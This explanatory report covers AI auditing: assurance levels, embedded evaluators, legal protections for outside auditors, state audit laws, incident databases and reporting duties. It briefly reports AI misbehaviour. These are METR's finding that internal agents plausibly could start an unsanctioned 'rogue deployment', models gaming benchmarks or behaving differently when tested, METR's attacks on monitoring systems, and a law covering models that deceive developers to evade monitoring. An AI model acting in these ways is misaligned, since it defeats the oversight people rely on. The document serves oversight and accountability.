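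The number of people who could do such work is hard to estimate, though California's new register of AI auditors should at least produce a count for one state. Brundage argues that any body supervising auditors would need to pay more than government salaries to attract the best AI specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations subcontract or form consortia, so that no single one needs every skill. They list achieving rapid growth in the number of auditors among the most urgent challenges, but Brundage warns of auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit.

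Audit organisations need security staff too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in the first, and probed METR's public-facing systems in the second. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An organisation with access to several companies' unreleased models is an attractive target, and few university groups or newsrooms could defend themselves as well as METR.

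### What auditors can see: the four assurance levels

In their AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), Brundage and colleagues grade an audit by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

An AAL-1 audit has a fixed end date and covers a particular system. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about that system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

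At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. The auditor could examine models that only employees use, information security and how managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. They list what auditors may need, in proportion to the level, including model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

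AAL-3 and AAL-4 auditing is not feasible yet. Auditors at these levels would assume even less and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. An AAL-4 audit would run continuously, and the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot refuses to help users make a dangerous virus. An AAL-1 auditor could try many requests over a fixed period and report how often the chatbot refused. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the records of past failures and ask engineers whether the company runs an unfiltered version internally. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be capable of catching a company that doctored those records or supplied a safer model just for the test. The auditor would also have to keep checking, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

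METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers in that position can check the company's reasoning but will struggle to discover what it left out. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic also shared extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, because it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

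Auditors cannot assess some risks without inside access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge. An auditor limited to public products could not have tested those models.

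### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and that outsiders must be able to verify that they are doing so.

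Anthropic committed to permanent access for outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) covers the announcement. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

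Being there in person helps auditors. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. An employee can explain which documents matter. But Chiodo thinks evaluators with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

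The history of banking gives some support to this worry about capture. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Federal Reserve had placed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings there and at the Fed. ProPublica and the radio program This American Life published parts of the recordings in 2014, and in some of them Fed supervisors sound strikingly deferential to the bank. Companies and evaluators can reduce the risk of capture, for instance by rotating staff in and out or by having someone other than the company pay them. The risk would be a poor reason to keep evaluators outside the company, where they see much less.

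The other main objection concerns redaction. Anthropic keeps the right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though Amodei rules out removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any such right makes the audit fail from the start. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

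The record so far is mixed. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but according to Jurkovic and colleagues it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the draft. For the November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. In a companion assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a sincere safety concern, but a company would also want to withhold such evidence for commercial reasons, so Edwards's point is reasonable.

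METR's right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets readers know that something is missing, but they still have to trust METR's account of what the hidden evidence shows. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators read the full report, while the public gets a redacted one. Regulators who read the full report could check whether the redactions were fair.

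### Auditors who have no invitation

METR's employees work at Anthropic with the company's permission, but a journalist or academic who tests a product from outside may have none. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one has been given. Many websites' terms of service forbid automated data collection and fake accounts, and audits often need both. If breaking those terms made access unauthorised, a researcher who created fictional job seekers to test a recruitment site for discrimination could in theory go to prison.

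Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later worked on the pymetrics audit, were among the researchers who challenged the law on these grounds. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge decided that merely violating a website's terms of service would not be a crime under the Act. The following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Prosecution for an ordinary audit now looks unlikely, although this is less clear when a researcher gets around a login or a technical block. A company can still sue for breach of contract.

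Companies can also simply disable auditors' accounts. Researchers at New York University built Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers installed to share the political ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. This let the researchers study how advertisers targeted people and find political ads that Facebook had failed to label. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that they stop. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, which also cut off their access to Facebook's own research tools.

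Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, as its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required. A senior FTC official replied that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Privacy is a fair concern when software collects data from people's browsers, but these volunteers had chosen to install it. No court had found that the researchers broke the law. Winning a computer misuse case would not have restored their accounts, so outside auditors need protection from losing access as well as from prosecution.

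One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise in law or company policy not to sue, prosecute or ban researchers who follow certain rules. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition covers finding security flaws, so a test for racial bias doesn't clearly qualify. Brundage lists safe harbours for auditors who find things that companies don't want to hear among the policies that interest AVERI. The new Illinois law on frontier AI prohibits retaliation against whistleblowers, but it covers only a developer's own employees who deal with the risk of serious incidents, not outside auditors.

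### State laws on audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

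The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a major customer such as Accenture could do the audit.

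Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect things like trade secrets and cybersecurity, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. If a developer misses an audit, only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. That fine alone won't deter a developer, but a public finding that it skipped its safety audit might.

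The independent audit is also narrow in scope. Each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor mainly checks that the framework exists, covers ten required topics and describes what the company actually does, so a developer that promises less will find it easier to pass. The pymetrics audit had the same limitation because it tested the company against its own claim. The Act also limits catastrophic risk to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, so it creates no demand for audits of hiring software.

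Its fixed computing threshold may also become outdated. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed rules would eventually replace such thresholds with ones based on what models can do, because the computing power needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall.

The other 2026 laws deal with the supply of auditors. In California, SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. If officials interpret "AI audit" broadly, newsrooms and university groups could have to register before they investigate a company. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a bill, which Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027.

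Unless a bill sets another date, California's constitution makes ordinary bills from the 2026 session effective on January 1, 2027, and Virginia's made them effective on July 1, 2026. Neither state's measures require a developer to buy an audit. But if California's standards are ready by 2028, auditors hired under the Illinois law could use them.

### Whether tools are the main shortage

Ojewale and colleagues' count of tools suggests that auditors need more software and guidance for discovering harms, reporting results and pressing for change. A competing view is that auditors mostly lack access and people who will act on their findings.

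Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 that had posted audit reports. Some of the others may not use such tools, and the law leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether their tools are covered, so outsiders can't tell how many broke it. Better audit software would have made little difference, because the main calculation is a ratio of selection rates, which anyone can do in a spreadsheet. It could have helped much more to have a regulator ask employers what tools they were using.

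Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, raises a different objection to frontier audits in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" puts "the cart before the horse", because companies seldom make structured claims about safety that can be clearly confirmed or refuted. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a benchmark may have learned to game it in training. Auditors would therefore lack an agreed test to run even if they had unlimited money and access.

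Cotra's argument is persuasive for loss of control but much weaker for hiring software, where the four-fifths rule has provided a rough standard for decades. The argument also makes redaction look more harmful. In Cotra's view, the field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement, and other researchers can't improve on a method without seeing the evidence behind it.

Auditors still need tools once they have access. Six people can't read a million documents, and Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. An academic auditing a hiring system probably lacks access and enforcement most. METR's team at Anthropic now needs agreed methods more than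 access, and even complete access won't solve the problem of models behaving differently when tested.

### The case for narrower audits

Developers often prefer a limited assessment, in which an outsider answers one agreed question and sees only the information needed to answer it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the largest developers, favours assessments designed for a particular purpose. Critics sometimes underrate the reasons for limiting access. Anthropic points out that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Each outsider who holds such information also gives thieves another target, as METR's security incidents suggest.

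Cost is another argument for narrow audits. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits, accept that costs rise with the assurance level and that automation will never remove all of them. Using scarce auditors to examine a whole company makes little sense if a customer only wants to know whether one product leaks data. Narrow questions also tend to get clear answers. Unlike many broad reviews, METR's three-week attacks on monitoring systems found specific vulnerabilities that the companies could fix.

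The company usually helps choose what auditors examine, so it can invite them to test what it does well and let the public assume that the result applies to everything else. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", meaning a conclusion about the whole drawn from a test of one part. For example, an auditor's report that a public chatbot refuses dangerous requests could be true even if employees use a version that doesn't. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change an audit's scope as problems emerge. A narrow audit with that freedom would keep much of the saving, because the auditor would look further only after finding a reason to.

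## How public incident databases collect and classify cases

Auditors without inside access to a company can still use public databases to look up how its AI systems have affected people. These databases create their records in very different ways, and the AI Incident Database is the easiest to follow because its editors publish their rules. Atherton and McGregor illustrate several of those rules with a case from April 2026, in which Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed a court document containing citations that AI had invented.

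### From a court filing to Incident 1558

Sullivan & Cromwell filed the document, an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings, on April 9. An opposing firm discovered the errors, according to OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026). On April 18 a partner, Andrew Dietderich, sent the judge an apology, which Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, called a rare public mea culpa. Press coverage began on April 21 with Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026), followed an hour later by Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026).

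Anyone can submit an article like these to the database. The submitter enters its web address, title, authors, date and full text, and indicates whether it describes an incident or only an issue. An editor then checks that a specific event occurred, that it meets the database's definition of an incident, and that at least one source supports the account. The motion qualifies because it reached a court. If a colleague had caught the false citations in a private draft, Atherton and McGregor would normally classify the case as a product error or an issue.

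The database keeps reports separate from incidents. A report is a source document, and an incident is the editors' short account of the event. The Law360 and Bloomberg Law articles describe the same motion, so they would belong to one incident, as would a later lawsuit or court sanction over it. *Incident 1558* in the AI Incident Database has three reports attached, compared with an average of almost five across the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports analysed in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Editors have to check for an existing record whenever a report arrives, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would suggest likely matches.

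The editor dated the incident April 9, when the firm filed the motion, rather than April 21, when the public heard about it. Editors use the date of a lawsuit or an article only when they can't establish when the harm happened, but they often can't. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, studied 1,901 incidents from several databases and had to use the listing date for 865 of them. Charts of incidents per year therefore partly reflect when people found out about the incidents.

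The record names Sullivan & Cromwell and Dietderich as deployers, along with the general classes "law firms" and "lawyers". Researchers can use these classes to find similar cases. The harmed parties include the court, the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner and the parties to the case. The record lists the developer only as "generative AI developers". The editors' rules forbid guessing the developer from a law firm's client list or from which products are popular. This is fair to the companies, but an auditor who searches for incidents involving a particular model won't find this one, even if that model wrote the citations.

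### How the other collections differ

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers and classifies news automatically. Its entry on the motion includes an AI-generated summary, an explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard, and a warning that the content does not represent the OECD's official views. Like the AI Incident Database, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository relies on human curators, and it also takes public submissions. Sidhu and colleagues quote the repository's definition of an incident, which covers sudden public events that cause "or potentially" cause harm. A team in Beijing released RiskNet, a far larger automated collection, in June 2026.

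| Collection | Source | What gets in | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, checked by editors | Alleged harm or near harm | 6,173 reports in May 2026; about 1,600 incidents |
| OECD monitor | News, sorted by software | Incidents and hazards, labelled separately | 6,129 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, after outside screening |
| AIAAIC | Human curation and public submissions | Public events with actual or potential harm | Over 4,500 reports |
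| RiskNet | News in bulk, plus the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | Reports of specific events involving AI risk | 54,386 incidents from 2016 to 2025 |

McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) gives the report total for the AI Incident Database, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the database's incident total. The OECD figure comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who first removed hazards and reports of harm that AI had not contributed to. They then merged duplicates across the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, both curated by hand, supplied 2,872 incidents between them, and adding the monitor's incidents more than tripled the total.

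RiskNet's much larger figure depends heavily on how its software matches articles about the same event. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that they started with about 683 million news items and trending topics. Keyword filters and a language model reduced these to 777,100 reports about AI risks, of which 264,776 described a specific event. To count as describing an event, a report must identify a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. Opinion pieces and policy debates go into a separate file.

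For each report, the software retrieves the 150 reports with the most similar text and the 150 with the most similar extracted facts, such as who was involved and what happened. A second model then judges whether each pair describes the same event. The team first tried grouping two reports whenever both matched a third, but this put more than 260,000 reports, nearly the whole collection, into one cluster. Under the final rule, a report joins a cluster only if it matches every report already there.

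The strict rule makes the opposite mistake of splitting single incidents into several clusters. In a test on 351 known incidents, the software produced 476 clusters, or 36% too many. If the same error applied to the full dataset, the count of 54,386 incidents would fall to about 40,000. However, the test used reports from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and the error rate may differ for ordinary news. The filter for specific events also missed about 24% of them in a hand-labelled sample. These two errors push the total in opposite directions, by unknown amounts in the full dataset.

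RiskNet also has limited international coverage despite its size. About two thirds of its event reports come from a single licensed feed of negative Chinese news about AI, and another 30% come from English-language news, so the extra reports would add little for someone studying harm in Brazil or Nigeria.

### Classifying by harm, by cause and by risk

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because people can reasonably classify the same event in different ways. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built one to record what harm occurred. Not every incident in the database meets its test for AI harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, the test requires an entity that experienced a harm and a direct link between that harm and the behaviour of an AI system.

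CSET separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of privacy. According to CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, data on tangible harm are more consistent because people can observe it. The scheme also records the sector where the incident occurred, whether physical objects were involved and how closely a human was supervising. Two annotators code each incident independently before a peer review.

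The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers why a system failed. Annotators record what the system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically. They mark each answer as "known" or "potential" and save the passage of text and the reasoning that support it. Outsiders seldom know the cause of a failure, so the "potential" label lets an expert record an informed guess without presenting it as fact.

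The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) schemes come from a repository of AI risks, and researchers later applied them to incidents. The domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven broad areas, such as misinformation and malicious actors, and 24 narrower ones. The AI Incident Database's page lists 23 narrower areas and RiskNet uses 25, so the categories may differ slightly among people using "the MIT taxonomy". The causal taxonomy classifies cases by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

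The codes below are one reasonable way to apply these schemes to the Sullivan & Cromwell motion. They don't come from the schemes' own annotators.

| Scheme | Question | Possible code for the motion |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | What harm occurred? | Probable financial loss from extra legal work; a human chose to use the AI's output |
| GMF | Why did the system fail? | Goal: drafting legal text (known). Technology: generative AI (known). Technical cause of the false citations: potential only |
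| MIT domain | What kind of risk was it? | False or misleading information |
| MIT causal | Who, with what intent, and when? | AI, unintentional, after deployment |

Several of these codes are debatable. The AI invented the citations, but a lawyer submitted them to a court, so "human" is also a defensible code for the responsible entity. The domain could be human-computer interaction if the coder thinks the main problem was that lawyers trusted the software too much. The financial loss is inferred from the work other people had to do to find and deal with the errors, and a strict CSET annotator might want evidence of an actual sum.

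An auditor writing a test for legal software would get most from a GMF record, but few incidents have one. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues counted CSET codes for 214 incidents and GMF codes for 188, when the database held over 750. GMF also doesn't suit incidents where nothing malfunctioned, such as a deepfake that does what its creator wanted. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview* classes about half of all reported incidents as intentional, so this excludes many cases.

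### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

Classifying incidents by hand was too slow to keep up with the AI Incident Database, so Simon Mylius built a tool that classifies them with a language model. The MIT AI Incident Tracker now uses the tool to classify every incident in the database under the MIT schemes and to assign each a risk level from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a two-step pipeline. In the first step, the model reads the raw reports, summarises the incident, lists the reported harms and chooses the risk categories. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list, because Mylius found that commentary in the original articles led the model to misclassify incidents. The pipeline saves a short justification for every decision, so readers can check the reason given for a classification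 they doubt.

The tracker rates severity separately for ten kinds of harm:

- physical harm
- financial loss
- damage to property
- damage to infrastructure
- harm to the environment
- loss of privacy
- violations of human or civil rights
- unequal treatment of different groups
- toxic or malicious content
- damage to democratic norms

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* scores harm in ten categories, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Mylius doesn't claim that a 3 for financial loss is as bad as a 3 for physical harm, so adding the ten scores would make no sense. The Sullivan & Cromwell motion would probably score low for financial loss and 1 in most other categories. Its most distinctive effect, a burden on the court, doesn't clearly fit any of the ten.

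In early spot checks, Mylius estimated that around 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from a human's. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more careful test. Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for each. The researchers compared eight language models' classifications with those labels.

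The two experts scored only 0.31 for agreement on severity, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference between ratings counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. A score of 0.31 means the experts' weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would have produced. They agreed more on the EU risk level, scoring 0.56.

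Several models matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on severity, risk domain and cause without any changes to their instructions. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when asked repeatedly, compared with 69% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, which had been among the best on severity.

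This evidence is limited. The researchers tested the instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them, so the final score may not carry over to new cases. The comparison also favours the models, because each expert's labels were compared with another individual's, while the models' labels were compared with ones that two people had already discussed and corrected, which are probably easier to match. And because the experts barely agree with each other on severity, matching them on it is a weak test. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one with some incidents held back for testing.

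Other studies suggest that models apply simple categories well but legal ones poorly. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 code the type of risk, who was harmed, and which companies provided or deployed the system. On 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder had a kappa of 0.92. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) tested how well a model could label companies' and governments' responses to incidents. Two people labelled the same 300 records and agreed on 931 of 1,417 labels, and the model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. But in tests, the model that classified all of RiskNet's incidents chose the right EU risk level only 54% of the time, though it identified the responsible entity correctly 80% of the time.

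Automated labels are therefore a good way to find cases, such as unintentional failures involving false information. An auditor should read the reports before relying on a severity score or a legal risk level, and shouldn't rank companies by either.

### When one failure happens thousands of times

The number of records in the AI Incident Database may not reflect how many times a system has failed. If a translation app makes the same offensive mistake for 5,000 users and a newspaper writes one article about it, the database might end up with one record. It might have 12 records for a model of self-driving car if reporters cover 12 separate crashes. The database's editors expect this problem, which Paeth and colleagues call multiplicity, to get worse as millions of people use the same chatbots.

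Their partial solution is the variant, a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Variants could let the database record repeated failures without a full entry for each. But the editors often can't tell whether an event is a variant. If another law firm filed invented citations and didn't name its software, nobody could tell whether the same system was responsible, so Atherton and McGregor would link the two cases as related incidents.

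It can also be hard to say when an incident begins and ends. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Outsiders don't know exactly when the faulty component came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because some children went into foster care. The database treats the scandal as one incident. Counting each family separately would show the scale better, but it would require private details about thousands of families that editors don't have and arguably shouldn't publish.

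Atherton and McGregor allow editors to create one record for a disinformation campaign and another for an event within it, such as a deepfake of a particular politician, if both are useful to look up. The same article can support both records. Someone counting incidents would then count the deepfake twice unless they noticed the link.

Some harms have no identifiable victims. One record concerns YouTube's recommendations, which allegedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues aren't sure that any individual viewer was harmed, but they include such cases because the damage may be to society. They admit that these incidents are the hardest to compare with others. But a chatbot outage doesn't count as an incident, even if thousands of people complain, unless it caused something serious, such as an interruption to emergency care.

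A company's incident count can rise without any new event, because editors merge the entries for two names when they discover that both refer to the same company. Researchers who publish counts should give the date they downloaded the data.

### What the records leave out

The standard incident record in the AI Incident Database has no field for the model's version, its logs or how much people use it. In the Sullivan & Cromwell record, the implicated system is listed only as the firm's "AI-assisted legal drafting workflow". Nobody outside the firm can reproduce the failure or check whether an update has fixed it without knowing which model the workflow used, what the lawyer asked for, and whether the software could look up real cases. Product names don't help much, because a chatbot can keep the same name for years while the model behind it changes completely.

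When the database held just over 1,000 reports, Turri and Dzombak, in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared its fields with those of AIAAIC and a third collection. They found that the records usually gave the sector and location but lacked critical information about causes, impacts and responses. They recommended that databases add system inputs and outputs, training data, and a timeline of changes such as retraining.

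Compulsory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but developers don't always have the information. Customers may connect a model to their own data and software, and Paeth and colleagues note that logs can be inadequate, corrupted or deliberately destroyed.

Incident databases lack usage figures, so they can't be used alone to calculate an incident rate. The record would look the same whether Sullivan & Cromwell used AI for one motion that year or for hundreds. Usage estimates from other sources and statistical corrections for unreported cases can sometimes help. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the harm found in a database as a lower bound on actual harm.

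News coverage also determines which harms get into the databases. Atherton and McGregor expect too many records about wealthy countries, famous companies and spectacular events, and too few about marginalised groups, private workplaces and routine administration. The Sullivan & Cromwell case involved a famous firm, a public court file and a written confession. By contrast, a tenant wrongly rejected by a small landlord's screening software might never learn that software was involved.

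The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. According to its *Harm Severity*, only one incident has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. AI may rarely cause such harm through a single identifiable event. Journalists would also struggle to report gradual harm, such as a slow fall in wages or a data centre's effect on a river, as an incident.

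The tracker and RiskNet both use versions of the MIT taxonomy, but their results for cyberattacks differ. Most of the tracker's recent incidents involving malicious actors are fraud and scams, and very few are cyberattacks. In RiskNet, the category that combines cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm is the second largest, at 18% of incidents. The difference could come from the Chinese news feed, the classifiers or both, so neither project's data is a reliable guide to how often AI is involved in cyberattacks.

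Incident databases sometimes record diffuse harms when the victims, such as news organisations, are good at attracting attention. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a 2024 incident in which independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms. An auditor looking for harm to welfare claimants or warehouse workers would do better to start with complaints, tribunal decisions and the people themselves, and use the incident databases to look for similar failures elsewhere.

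## What companies must report, and why they hold back the rest

Public incident databases lack model versions, logs and usage figures mostly because the companies that build and run AI systems withhold them. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some companies to report some incidents, but the reports go to officials and cover far fewer events than the databases do.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

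European law has two separate reporting duties. The first, the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, covers providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement. The provider must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where it happened. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four outcomes that make an incident serious:

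- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers don't have to report near misses. They must report an incident as soon as they have established that the system caused it, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. If a provider learned on March 1 that its hiring software had unlawfully rejected women, its report would be due no later than March 16, though it could send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

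The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule helps investigators, because a company that patches its software immediately may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

It is unclear whether any company has to follow Article 73 yet. The article took effect on August 2, 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU had published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed much of the law on high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The law firm Steptoe explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and that duties the amendments don't address keep their old dates. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change.

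But Section 1 of Chapter III defines which systems are high-risk. Its rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The most natural reading is that the reporting duty exists but covers no systems until then. Final guidance would help. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft that November.

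The second European duty, in Article 55, covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. They must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and possible remedies, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The article does not set a deadline in days. National Law Review notes that the 2026 amendments did not delay this duty, so it applies now. The amendments also expand the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

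California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
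- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the fourth category includes events that have not yet hurt anyone. The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The original bill was broader. According to a California State Assembly analysis (2025), legislators restricted some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly describes such changes as meant to address opponents' concerns.

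New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version set a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. Under the terms announced then, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, but the act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, so they have no duty to report under it yet.

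| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National regulator | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | In effect, but probably covers no systems until December 2027 |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Applies |
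| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Applies |
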